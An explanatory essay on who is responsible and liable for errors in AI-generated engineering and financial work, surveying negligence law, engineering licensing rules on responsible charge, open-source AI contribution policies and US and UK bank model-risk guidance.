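# Responsibility and liability for errors in AI-generated engineering and financial work

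## What does it mean to be responsible for professional work?

Professional responsibility covers the duties that engineers, accountants, financial analysts and others take on when they put their names to work. Some of these duties come with a licence, some come from a contract with a client or employer, and the rest come from the general law of negligence. They developed around work that a person had done or supervised, but much professional work now starts as AI output. Webber and Newkirk (2026), in *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers*, cite a Gallup finding that 68% of professional services workers were using AI by February 2026. The two accountants also take the usual view that the professional or business that relied on AI output is responsible for errors in it, not the company that developed the system.

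The word "responsible" covers several kinds of responsibility, which can fall on different people. The person who signs the work often cannot explain how the AI system reached its answer. If that person can show that someone properly checked the output, whether the inability to explain it matters depends largely on the kind of responsibility in question.

### Two cases

In the first of two invented cases, a licensed engineer uses an AI tool to produce a schedule of 200 steel connections, the joints that hold a building's frame together. The engineer then seals the schedule, stamping and signing it to take professional responsibility for it. Two of the connections are too weak, and one of them fails, injuring a worker and costing the building's owner $2 million in repairs and delay.

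In the other case, an analyst signs off on a loan-pricing model that an AI system built. The model sets what each borrower pays, largely from the estimated chance that the borrower will default. The lender loses money because of a hidden error in the model, but nobody is hurt and nothing collapses.

### Cause, role, answerability and liability

Discussions of responsibility usually start with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used a story about a drunken sea captain to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. The commentary *Hart on Responsibility* sets out the four he identified: role, cause, liability and mental capacity. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the list for AI by taking capacity for granted and putting moral responsibility in its place. For signed professional work, the most important part of moral responsibility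 is the duty to give reasons. Replacing moral responsibility with that duty gives four senses: causing the error, holding the role, owing reasons, and owing money or facing a penalty.

Causing an error is the least demanding of these. Porter and colleagues count anything as causally responsible if it was a cause, even if it wasn't the main one. They borrow a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. For the failed connection, such a set would include the tool's bad output, the engineer's seal, the fabricator building exactly what the schedule showed, and the load on the joint that day. Without any one of these, the others would not have been enough to bring down the joint. So the tool, the engineer, and the fabricator are all causes, even though the fabricator did nothing wrong.

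When people talk about someone's responsibilities, they usually mean that person's role, the tasks and duties that come with a job. The engineer's role was to make sure the connections were adequate before sealing them. US licensing law also requires the engineer to have "responsible charge" of the work, which means directly controlling and personally supervising it. The analyst's role was to find out whether the model was sound.

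Answerability is the duty to give reasons for one's work to those entitled to ask, whether or not anything went wrong. Antony Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) distinguishes it from liability with the example of a driver who admits to hitting and wrecking someone else's car. The owner can demand an explanation at once, but cannot fairly blame the driver yet. The driver would not be to blame if they had swerved to miss a child, or if the steering had suddenly failed. But they could still be blamed if they had swerved to miss a snail, or if the steering had failed and they had never had the car checked.

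Duff was writing about morality and criminal law, not claims for compensation, but the steering example applies well to those claims too. Duff contrasts these excuses with a denial that one was driving at all. "The software got it wrong" is much closer to the excuse that the steering failed, though it can sound like the denial. The person who offers it still has to answer for the work, and whether the excuse succeeds depends on what that person had checked beforehand.

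Liability is the legal obligation to pay, or to suffer a penalty, for harm or for breach of a rule. It often falls on someone other than the party who made the mistake. In the UK Supreme Court case *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), a contractor had designed and installed the foundations of two offshore wind farms in line with an international standard. The agency that published the standard had given the wrong value in one formula for δ, the roughness of rolled steel surfaces, by a factor of about ten. The calculations therefore greatly overstated the strength of the foundations, which started to fail shortly after completion. The contractor had complied with the standard "without negligence", according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's note on the case, *MT Højgaard A/S -v- E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East*, but still had to pay the €26.25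 million repair cost. The contract also required a design that would ensure a lifetime of twenty years, and the court held that a contractor who promises a result generally takes the risk that the prescribed design cannot deliver it.

An employer can be liable with less involvement than that. If an employee carelessly crashes a company car while on company business, the employer may have to pay for the injuries, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It seems to conflict with the view of Porter and colleagues, who list causation as a necessary condition of liability. According to *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, a person can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The two positions are consistent if liability requires that someone's wrong caused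 the harm, but not that this someone is the person who pays.

An AI tool can hold very little of this responsibility. It can cause an error or have a task, but it cannot be legally liable. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, explains that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. If no person or company is liable for the output, the loss stays with whoever suffered it. The Law Commission calls this a "liability gap" and adds that such gaps are not unique to AI. Plenty of harm that humans do also gives nobody a legal claim.

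### How liability arises

Most claims over bad professional work rest on negligence, on contract, or on some form of liability without fault. They ask for different things.

A claimant in negligence ordinarily has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss. Duty means that the defendant owed this claimant some level of care. Motorists owe reasonable care to pedestrians and other drivers, while doctors owe their patients the stricter standard of the medical profession.

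Professionals breach their duty when they fall below the standard of care, which is the skill and care that a reasonably competent member of the profession would have used in the same circumstances. *The design professional's standard of care* (2025), from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), stresses that this standard does not require perfection and is not applied with hindsight. Similarly, the New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction for architects, which a footnote adapts for engineers, warns that "unsatisfactory results, alone, are not necessarily evidence of lack of skill". So two bad connections out of 200 do not prove negligence. The claimant has to identify something that a competent engineer would have done and this one did not, and it is hard to say what competence requires of someone relying on an AI tool.

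Causation has two parts. First, the harm must not have happened but for the breach. Suppose an engineer skipped a check that the standard of care required, but the check would have missed the flaw anyway. The claim fails because the engineer's carelessness made no difference. Second, the link between the breach and the harm must be close enough, which usually depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

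The Law Commission works through an example suggesting that harm caused by opaque AI can still be foreseeable, at least in English law. A household robot that has passed an enormous number of safety tests injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. The exact mechanism does not have to be foreseeable. It is enough that running a robot around a home with an infant in it carries a foreseeable risk of this sort of injury, even a very small one. By the same reasoning, an engineer gains little from arguing that nobody could have predicted *why* the tool would undersize a joint, because it is foreseeable that a joint could be undersized and that people could be hurt if it failed. The robot's makers have a better defence in arguing that they did not breach their duty of care, since they may not have been negligent if they took all reasonable precautions.

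The last element is loss, where the injured worker starts from a stronger position in negligence than the lender. Courts readily hear negligence claims for personal injury and property damage. US courts have been less willing to hear them for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

A claimant can also sue in contract, by showing that the other side broke a term. If the term promised a result, it may not matter how careful anyone was, as the wind-farm contractor found. But with very limited exceptions, the parties to a contract owe its duties only to each other. The building's owner may well have a contract with the engineer's firm, but the worker almost certainly does not.

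Liability without fault includes vicarious liability, where an employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer did nothing wrong. It also includes product liability. In the US, according to the Congressional Research Service, the injured person must prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The seller is liable even if it was careful. Part of the rationale is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injured.

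Professional discipline is separate from all of these. A licensing board decides whether a licence holder met the standards of the profession, not who owes whom money. According to the Maryland Department of Labor's *File a Complaint* page for engineers, the state board takes complaints about incompetence, misrepresentation or plan stamping, but treats disputes over money as contractual matters outside its jurisdiction.

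Gregory Bombardier, a Vermont engineer, tested how far that separation goes. His client was an insurance company, but someone else made the complaint that led to disciplinary charges, which he argued was unfair. According to VTDigger's *SCOV Law* (2020), the state's Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a person who complains about an engineer need not be a client or have suffered any harm. The court also wrote, in the ruling reproduced in Justia's *In re Gregory J. Bombardier* (2018), that the possibility of a lawsuit for damages does not remove the engineer's independent duty to avoid unprofessional conduct.

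The other weak connection in the schedule held. Because it has injured nobody, there are no grounds for a personal injury claim over it, but a licensing board can ask about it as freely as about the one that failed.

### Two meanings of "cannot explain"

When engineers or analysts admit that they cannot explain an AI system's output, they could mean two different things. There may be no process explanation, which is an account of how the system arrived at the output, or there may be no justification, which is grounds for believing that the output is correct.

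Users of current AI normally have no explanation of how it produced an output. The Law Commission notes that even technical experts and the developers of machine-learning models have difficulty knowing why a model produces the outputs it does.

A justification can still exist. Suppose a beam puts 60 kips (60,000 pounds of force) on a joint, and the tool has called for four bolts. The design code allows about 18 kips per bolt, or about 72 in total, so the bolts pass. If the tool had called for three, the total would have been about 54, and the engineer would have caught the mistake. This arithmetic doesn't depend on how the tool chose the number of bolts. The plates, the welds and the end of the beam need their own checks.

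The opposite also happens. In the wind-farm case, the full method was published, including δ. A designer could have described every step from the standard to the finished foundation, and the foundation would still have failed.

The loan model is harder to check because no code book lists the correct price of a loan. The analyst can compare the model's predictions with what past borrowers did, but one borrower's default is almost no evidence of whether the price was right, and a mistake in the historical data could distort the model and the test in the same way. Sometimes the only practical way to find such an error is to look at how the model gets its answers. This is a reason to accept process explanations as one possible source of justification among others.

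Engineers have faced part of this problem for decades. SGH's *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence and Its Use by AEC Design Professionals* (2024), which an engineer at that firm wrote with a lawyer, points out that licensed engineers already use analysis software to size beams, and that the result still counts as engineering because the engineer makes the decisions. Few of those engineers could explain how the program works internally, but somebody could, because conventional software follows rules that people wrote down and gives the same output for the same input.

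SGH accepts that AI is different because it makes more of the decisions and does not always make them explicitly. It advises checking AI output much as one would check another person's work, looking for blind spots and illogical leaps ("after all, we are black boxes ourselves!"). The comparison has some merit, since an engineer who signs for a junior colleague's calculations has never had an account of what went on in the colleague's head. But SGH concedes that a colleague under questioning gives verbal and non-verbal cues that an AI response lacks. The steel schedule shows another limit of the comparison. If a conventional program had sized 198 connections correctly, it would very probably have sized two more of the same type correctly, because it would have applied the same rules. A learned model offers much less assurance of that kind, so the 198 good connections were weak evidence about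 the other two.

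## What must an engineer be able to explain before signing?

A licensing board that investigates the steel schedule will start with the engineer whose name is on it. US states generally let only licensed engineers seal engineering documents, and the industry calls the engineer who seals a project's design the engineer of record. That one person has to answer for the design, even if dozens of people worked on it and an AI tool produced most of it.

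Engineers may seal work only if they had responsible charge of it, so what they must be able to explain depends on what responsible charge requires. Licensing boards developed that requirement for supervising people.

### Responsible charge in North Carolina

Under North Carolina's administrative code (21 NCAC 56.0701(d)), engineers may not seal a document unless they were in responsible charge "through direct control and personal supervision". When they delegate tasks, they need "full professional knowledge of and control over the work". They must have the authority to change or reject the work, and must use it both as the work develops and at the end. They must know the work's scope and limits and accept full responsibility for it. They must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to demonstrate their knowledge.

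The duty to answer questions is a form of answerability, and it covers engineering decisions, such as the choice in the steel schedule to put four bolts in a joint. If the board asks why there are four, the engineer can show from the load and the design code that four are enough and three are not. The rule requires this justification, but not a process explanation of how the tool arrived at four. An engineer who could only reply that the tool chose four would not meet this duty, even if four was right.

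In negligence, the claimant has to prove that the engineer fell below the standard of care, but before the North Carolina board, engineers have to demonstrate responsible charge. This includes keeping calculations, drawings and other records, as the board's lawyer, Tripp (2024), explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*. An engineer who checked all 200 connections but threw the calculations away could face discipline over a sound design. Almost anyone can prompt the board's questions. Members of the public were the source of 47% of its engineering cases and other professional engineers of 21%, according to Evans (2026) in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation for the board.

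Until May 2024, according to Tripp, engineers in the state could have responsible charge only over their own employees. The amended rule also lets them supervise subcontractors, but requires more of them. To help engineers judge whether they have done enough, Tripp recommends ten questions that a former board member, Stacey Smith, published in 2016 with human staff in mind. Some apply easily to an AI tool, because the engineer can still set the criteria, require changes and spend enough time on the work to understand the details. Others apply poorly, such as whether the engineer trained the people doing the work and is familiar with their capabilities and methods. An engineer can learn an AI tool's capabilities by testing it, but even its developers have difficulty explaining its methods. Tripp does not say how many of the questions an engineer can answer badly and still have done enough.

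The rule's wording also has a gap, but it probably doesn't exempt engineers who use AI. The rule requires full professional knowledge from engineers who delegate "to others" or take over another engineer's work, and one could argue that running a program isn't delegating to anyone. But engineers must have direct control of anything they seal, whoever or whatever produced it, and the state board, NCBELS, has applied the whole list of duties to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Guidelines carry less legal weight than a rule, but the board that issued these also hears the complaints.

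The guidelines' most demanding requirement is that engineers must be able to reproduce the AI's output without any AI program. For the steel schedule, this tests the engineer's own competence. Someone who can design a bolted connection by hand meets the requirement without knowing how the tool works. NCBELS also tells engineers not to use AI on projects where they lack established competence, so the requirement seems meant to stop them from using AI for work they could not do themselves.

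The test is less clear for a tool that searches thousands of possible frames for the lightest one, because NCBELS does not define what it means to reproduce the output. No engineer could repeat that search by hand, though a good one could confirm that the chosen frame is strong enough. If reproducing the output means arriving at the same frame, engineers in North Carolina cannot use AI for one of the jobs it is best suited to, but they can if confirming the frame by conventional calculation is enough.

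### A checked report and a barely checked design

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on invented cases. These guide engineers, but no one can lose a licence because of them. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2) concerns an environmental engineer, Engineer A, who has two jobs for the same client. One is to write a report on a chemical contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site that Engineer A has observed for over a year. The other is to prepare plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure there.

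Engineer A is technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review drafts has just retired. So Engineer A uses AI, including drafting software that is new to the market and unfamiliar to the engineer.

For the report, Engineer A gives the client's information to the tool, refines the result with a few prompts, and then checks it thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching online for its phrasing in case the tool has copied it. Engineer A gives the plans only a cursory review, makes some adjustments to suit the site, and seals both documents. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people had written it. In the plans, the client finds misaligned dimensions and discovers that the tool has left out safety features that local regulations require.

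The board drew on two of its older opinions. In Case 90-6, it had found that engineers could ethically seal documents made with computer-assisted drafting and design, whether they had prepared the documents themselves or had directed and controlled the engineers who did. But they needed to understand the software's limits, and the board worried that they would rely on it too heavily.

In Case 98-3, a CD-ROM was advertised as making the design of any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse ("Never designed a highway before? No problem."). An engineer with no experience in the field ordered it and started offering design services. The board found this unethical because technology must not replace engineering judgment.

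In Case 24-2, the board held that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing them. Engineer A was competent, unlike the buyer of the CD-ROM, and the board had accepted computer-assisted design decades earlier. The new point is that a competent engineer with an acceptable tool can still lose control of the work by not examining it properly.

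The board judged the report more favorably, holding that Engineer A's thorough review had kept it under the engineer's direction and control, much as if an intern had written the first draft. It still found the use of AI partly unethical because Engineer A had not cited the necessary technical sources and had uploaded the client's private information without permission. Neither problem concerned the report's accuracy. The board thought that uploading the information to an "open-source" tool amounted to making it public. People can run open-source software on their own computers, so that is not always true, but the worry is reasonable for a tool that sends data to someone else.

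NSPE's board also said that engineers should set constraints in advance, challenge the AI tool's recommendations, and understand its outputs before accepting them. This is again a demand for justification. The board accepted the review of the report without asking Engineer A to explain how the tool had written it.

Case 24-2 is less useful for judging how much checking is enough, because its hypothetical facts make the answer easy. The careful review left no known errors, while the cursory one missed serious errors, which the board treated as further evidence of poor diligence. In practice, an engineer might review 200 connections carefully and still miss two, or barely glance at plans that turn out to be fine. Responsible charge is about control of the work, so the engineer who barely glanced should still be in breach, but the board did not have to decide that.

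### Can anyone be in responsible charge of a one-step design?

In Case 24-2, NSPE's board quoted the society's definition of responsible charge, which requires engineers to be actively engaged "from conception to completion". Reviewing documents after they are prepared, without involvement in the design, does not count. But an AI tool may turn a page of requirements into finished plans in one step, leaving no design process for the engineer to join. On a strict reading, even an engineer who recalculated every connection in the steel schedule would only have reviewed it, and so would not meet the definition.

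The board did not read the definition that strictly for the report. Engineer A did both jobs in much the same way, supplying information, letting a tool produce a draft, and adjusting the result. The main difference was the quality of the review, which was enough to keep the report under Engineer A's direction and control. However, a report arguably involves fewer design decisions than a set of plans, and the tool may have done little of the groundwater analysis, since the client singled out the introduction as the polished part. The board's treatment of the report therefore gives some support to the view that one-step designs can meet the definition, but it does not settle the question.

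The engineer conceives much of the design before the tool runs. For the steel schedule, the engineer lays out the frame, works out the loads, chooses the design code and limits the tool to connections that the fabricator can make. Afterwards, the engineer can treat each connection as a proposal and calculate whether it is adequate. Accepting four bolts for a reason is also an engineering decision, even if the number came from the tool. If the proposals are poor, the engineer can change the constraints and run the tool again, so there is still work in progress, although each draft takes seconds.

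Checking the tool's work is less effective when the tool designs a whole building, including where the columns go, how the frame resists wind and which loads to allow for. An engineer who checks the beams using the tool's list of loads will not notice a load that the tool omitted. To be in control of the design, the engineer has to work out the loads independently and trace them down to the foundations, which takes much of the time the tool saved.

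Licensing law already has a procedure for taking over someone else's design. The North Carolina Administrative Code covers engineers who step in when the responsible engineer is unavailable and those who adopt plans sealed by an out-of-state engineer. Before the 2024 amendment, such a successor had to perform and document all the professional services, including the calculations and building code research, but did not have to redo the drafting. The same division would suit AI designs quite well, with the engineer redoing the engineering and keeping the drawings. But an engineer adopting out-of-state plans has an advantage over one adopting an AI design, because another licensed engineer has already taken responsibility for the plans and may still be available to answer questions about them.

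An engineer can probably be in responsible charge of a one-step design by setting the problem and then redoing enough of the engineering to give a reason for each important decision. Neither NSPE nor NCBELS gives an example of a one-step design that passed, so an engineer who relies on this reading is taking a risk. An engineer who first sees the plans when asked to seal them is in a much worse position, because that is plan stamping, which boards disciplined engineers for long before AI.

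### What other engineering bodies require

Engineers and Geoscientists BC, a Canadian regulator, goes further than its US counterparts in expecting engineers to understand how an AI tool reaches its output. Version 1.0 of its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has also adopted as a guideline, advises against relying on AI outputs for projects with safety or environmental risks unless the engineer understands "the underlying processes and reasoning". Taken literally, this rules out most current AI for structural engineering, however well the engineer checks the results.

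Engineers and Geoscientists BC probably did not mean this literally, because much of its advisory explains how to check AI systems that an engineer might not fully understand. Engineers may need to run a range of test cases, record the inputs and outputs, and note the version of the tool. If the system keeps learning during use, they may have to validate its outputs every time. The advisory also suggests asking whether the engineer could have produced the same result by conventional methods. These checks would have little point for safety work if engineers could never rely on an output there without explaining how the AI produced it. Still, an engineer in British Columbia who seals a well-checked design without that explanation has to defend the decision against the advisory's plain wording.

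Under the guidance, engineers may not need to document help with grammar, but if AI generates results or makes design decisions, they must document its use as fully as if they had done the calculations themselves. They must keep those records for at least ten years after the project ends. High-risk work also needs an independent review by another engineer.

In July 2026 Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, published the *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* by Cortis, Edman and colleagues. Under its standard, which is close to the one in Case 24-2, engineers should approve only work they understand sufficiently and can justify from engineering principles, evidence and standards. They also need a working understanding of the tool, including its typical strengths and failures, but this requires far less than explaining how it reached a particular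 answer.

Cortis and colleagues match the checks to the risk. A basic review is enough when AI tidies up the text of a report. For preliminary analysis, a competent engineer needs to compare the output with known data, calculations or standards. If AI influences a safety-critical design or a formal sign-off, engineers should verify that the output is correct, validate that it suits its purpose, trace it back to its data and assumptions, and get an independent review. For example, a connection that passes every strength calculation would still fail validation if nobody could reach the bolts to tighten them.

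The American Society of Civil Engineers is much less specific. In Policy Statement 573, ASCE (2024) says that civil engineers must remain responsible for their projects and that AI cannot be accountable or replace a licensed engineer's judgment. The policy sets no specific duty to understand the tool, verify its output or keep records. In a magazine article the following year, ASCE linked the policy to engineers' existing ethical duties and warned that overreliance on AI could tempt them to work beyond their competence.

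| Guidance | What the engineer should understand | Verification | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE, Case 24-2 | The output | At least as much scrutiny as for human work | Technical citations, but no general duty to keep records |
| NCBELS | The output, and the tool's capabilities and limits | Validation, and the ability to reproduce the output without AI | Inputs, outputs, methods, tool assessments and validation |
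| Engineers and Geoscientists BC | The reasoning behind the output, where safety or the environment is at risk | Documented checks, and independent review of high-risk work | At least ten years |
| Cortis and colleagues | The work, and broadly how the tool operates | In proportion to the risk | AI use that affects technical decisions |
| ASCE, Policy Statement 573 | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |

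All of this guidance is for engineers who use AI. NSPE also wants people who build or oversee safety-critical AI to meet the standards of engineering licensure, which would put duties on people other than the engineer who signs.

### Telling the client

Engineers might also have to disclose that they used AI. Case 24-2 is not entirely consistent on this. NSPE's board reasoned in its discussion that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents, which warranted disclosure because the society's code requires engineers to credit others' work. In its conclusion, however, the board compared AI to other design software and found no professional or ethical duty to disclose it unless the contract requires it. The board only encouraged engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

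The conclusion is easier to defend. Credit belongs to people, and engineers do not usually credit their analysis software. A client has a stronger reason to want to know about AI use if it changes the risk. Engineers and Geoscientists BC takes roughly this approach. It has no explicit disclosure rule, but engineers must assess and document the risks of using AI and should consider sharing them with the client. Disclosure does not replace checking, however. The plans would still have lacked the safety features if Engineer A had told the client that AI drafted them.

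### Software engineers

Most software engineers need no licence and have no seal. But some large open-source projects, where volunteers and company employees submit code for others to review, have adopted rules about AI that closely resemble responsible charge.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, requires contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents may not add that line. A human must review all the AI-generated code, then add the line and take full responsibility for the contribution. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy originated in a late 2025 meeting where senior kernel developers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable.

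The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they cannot, they should not submit it. The maintainers, who decide which code to accept, can ask for a more detailed explanation to check that the contributor fully understands how the code works. Contributors must also be open about how they used the tool, for instance by including short prompts or summarising long sessions, but they do not have to explain why the model wrote one line and not another.

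LLVM, a widely used collection of tools for building compilers, has a similar policy. Kleckner (2026) was still discussing its wording in January, in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*. LLVM requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated text and code before asking anyone else to look at it. Contributors count as the author, are fully accountable, and should be able to answer questions during review. The project bans AI agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, and advises newcomers to start with small changes they can fully understand.

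These projects have a different motive from licensing boards. LLVM is mainly protecting its reviewers' time, since AI has made it easy to produce code that somebody else must spend hours checking. The penalty is also milder, as maintainers can reject the code. But LLVM does give weight to evidence of correctness. Its policy cites as a good example a contribution that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's changes to a program preserve its behaviour, and calls the proof "a strong signal of value and correctness". Such a proof is an unusually strong justification, whether a person or a model wrote the code, but the contributor must still be able to discuss the work.

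It is hard to tell how much of this code AI writes. For most of 2026, the Linux kernel project asked contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that, as of October, about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 carried the tag. The true share is probably much higher, because many contributors did not know about the tag and others left it out on purpose. But a tagged change may contain only a little AI-written code.

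Kernel developers decided in October to drop the tag because it was so unreliable. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change. The November version of the rules omits the tag, but Linuxiac notes that the proposal did not change the guidelines on tool-generated content, which still call for openness. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that developers now want the information in the cover letter, which introduces a set of changes, instead of in the permanent record of each change. The author objects that when serious defects appear later, it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced them. This is a real drawback, although the tag would not have helped much either, since most people may have ignored it.

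Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes restrictions on AI tools but expects developers to understand what they are doing. That same month, according to Slashdot, he submitted changes that Anthropic's Claude Code had written under his direction. Torvalds ran the speed tests himself, and one artificial test ran 23 times faster. Other developers then found a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations happen to run in a certain order. A speed test can easily miss such a bug, even when the person running it knows the system as well as anyone.

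## What must a bank or financial firm be able to explain?

The analyst who signed off on the loan-pricing model has no professional seal, and approving such a model usually doesn't require a licence that a board could revoke. If a regulator investigates, it will deal mainly with the lender, so the lender's ability to explain the model matters more than the analyst's. Financial regulators place most duties on firms, and UK regulators also hold named senior managers to account, even if they never saw the faulty document.

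### Model validation in US banks

From 2011 to 2026, US banks followed SR 11-7, a guidance letter on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Model risk is the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third federal bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

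The central idea of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. Those people needed competence, an incentive to look closely, and enough influence that the bank would act on their findings. These requirements ruled out the analyst who built the model and any junior reviewer whose findings the bank would ignore.

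Much of this challenge took place during model validation, the independent testing of whether a financial model is sound and fit for use. Validators checked the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data made sense for its purpose. They also compared its predictions with real results and kept monitoring it after launch in case customers or markets changed.

Comparing the loan-pricing model's predictions with past results might miss the error. For example, the lender's old records might include how many times its collections department called each borrower. Borrowers who fell behind received many calls, so the count predicts default extremely well in those records. New applicants have received none, so the model rates nearly all of them as safe and prices their loans too low. The model still predicts very accurately when the analyst tests it on thousands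 of old loans it was not trained on, because those records contain the count too. On 10,000 new loans, it might predict 200 defaults where 400 occur. At $6,000 per default, the extra 200 would cost the lender $1.2 million, and the first signs may not appear until months after launch.

A review of conceptual soundness has a good chance of catching this error. A validator could list the inputs that most affect the predictions, see the number of collections calls at the top, and ask how the lender could know it before making the loan. The validator does not need to know why the AI system included that input, but does need to know something about how the finished model works, which is more than the engineer needed to check four bolts.

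### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation, but allows different ways of assessing conceptual soundness. Evaluating the underlying theory may be important for some models, while for others it may be more practical to compare the model with other models or to use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input affected the output. So a bank can validate a model that nobody can fully explain, although the agencies treat complexity as a source of risk.

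They take a similar approach to models that a bank buys. A vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, but the bank should still understand the model's design and development data, and keep checking that the model is accurate and fit for purpose.

In other ways the agencies weakened the guidance. SR 11-7 was not law either, but examiners often criticised banks for falling short of it. Under the new text, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new guidance lets each bank decide when to review its models. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may matter to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models.

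The largest gap in the guidance is that it does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). According to a footnote, both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning.

If the AI system wrote the loan-pricing model as a conventional statistical model, the guidance covers that model but not the system that wrote it. If a large language model instead reads each application and sets the price, the guidance does not apply. Banks have therefore lost the common guidance for some of the tools that are hardest to explain. The agencies' reason is somewhat persuasive, since detailed standards from April could easily have been out of date by December. But a bank might also mistake the exclusion for permission to use these tools freely.

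In the April bulletin, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", particularly on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. As of early December, they had apparently not issued it.

### What still binds a bank that uses generative AI

Under the same footnote that excludes generative AI, banks should use their own risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls for it. Banks cannot face criticism merely for departing from the guidance, but the Federal Reserve notes that supervisors may still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly. A lender that used a language model to price loans without testing it could face action for unsafe or unsound practices, even if no guidance specified which tests to run.

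Other laws apply regardless of the technology. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, an anonymous post on a compliance blog, cites information-security standards for customer data and fair-lending rules on credit decisions. In its example, a bank buys an AI assistant to help analysts sort credit applications. The bank classifies the assistant as generative AI and marks it as outside the model-risk guidance, though its output influences who gets a loan. If no other department takes charge of the assistant, nobody will have approved it, checked the vendor or monitored the results.

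The guidance on vendors may change soon. The agencies proposed a new version in September (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and gave the public more time to respond in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On November 4, the OCC announced a framework for its own examiners in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is essentially the US government's new name for AI, following an executive order this autumn. The framework (OCC, 2026) is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, and it covers credit decisions.

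Under the OCC's supervisory framework, the strength of a bank's controls could depend more on what would happen if the AI failed than on how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of several factors that a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI, alongside the effect on customers and whether anyone can reverse the decision. The law firm adds that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards.

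State regulators have given more practical detail. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Some officials also want stricter federal supervision. Attorneys general want Congress to reverse federal agencies' practice of leaving agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

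### Named managers in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm divides responsibility for its main activities among named people. The firm asks the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, to approve each person, and a formal statement records that person's responsibilities. These senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in their areas.

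When a breach occurs, the FCA can penalise the manager for failing in this duty only if it shows that they did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in their position. This test resembles the standard of care in negligence. The regulator bears the burden of proof, whereas an engineer in North Carolina has to demonstrate responsible charge. In practice, however, senior managers have to be able to show that they understood and controlled the risks in their areas, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026).

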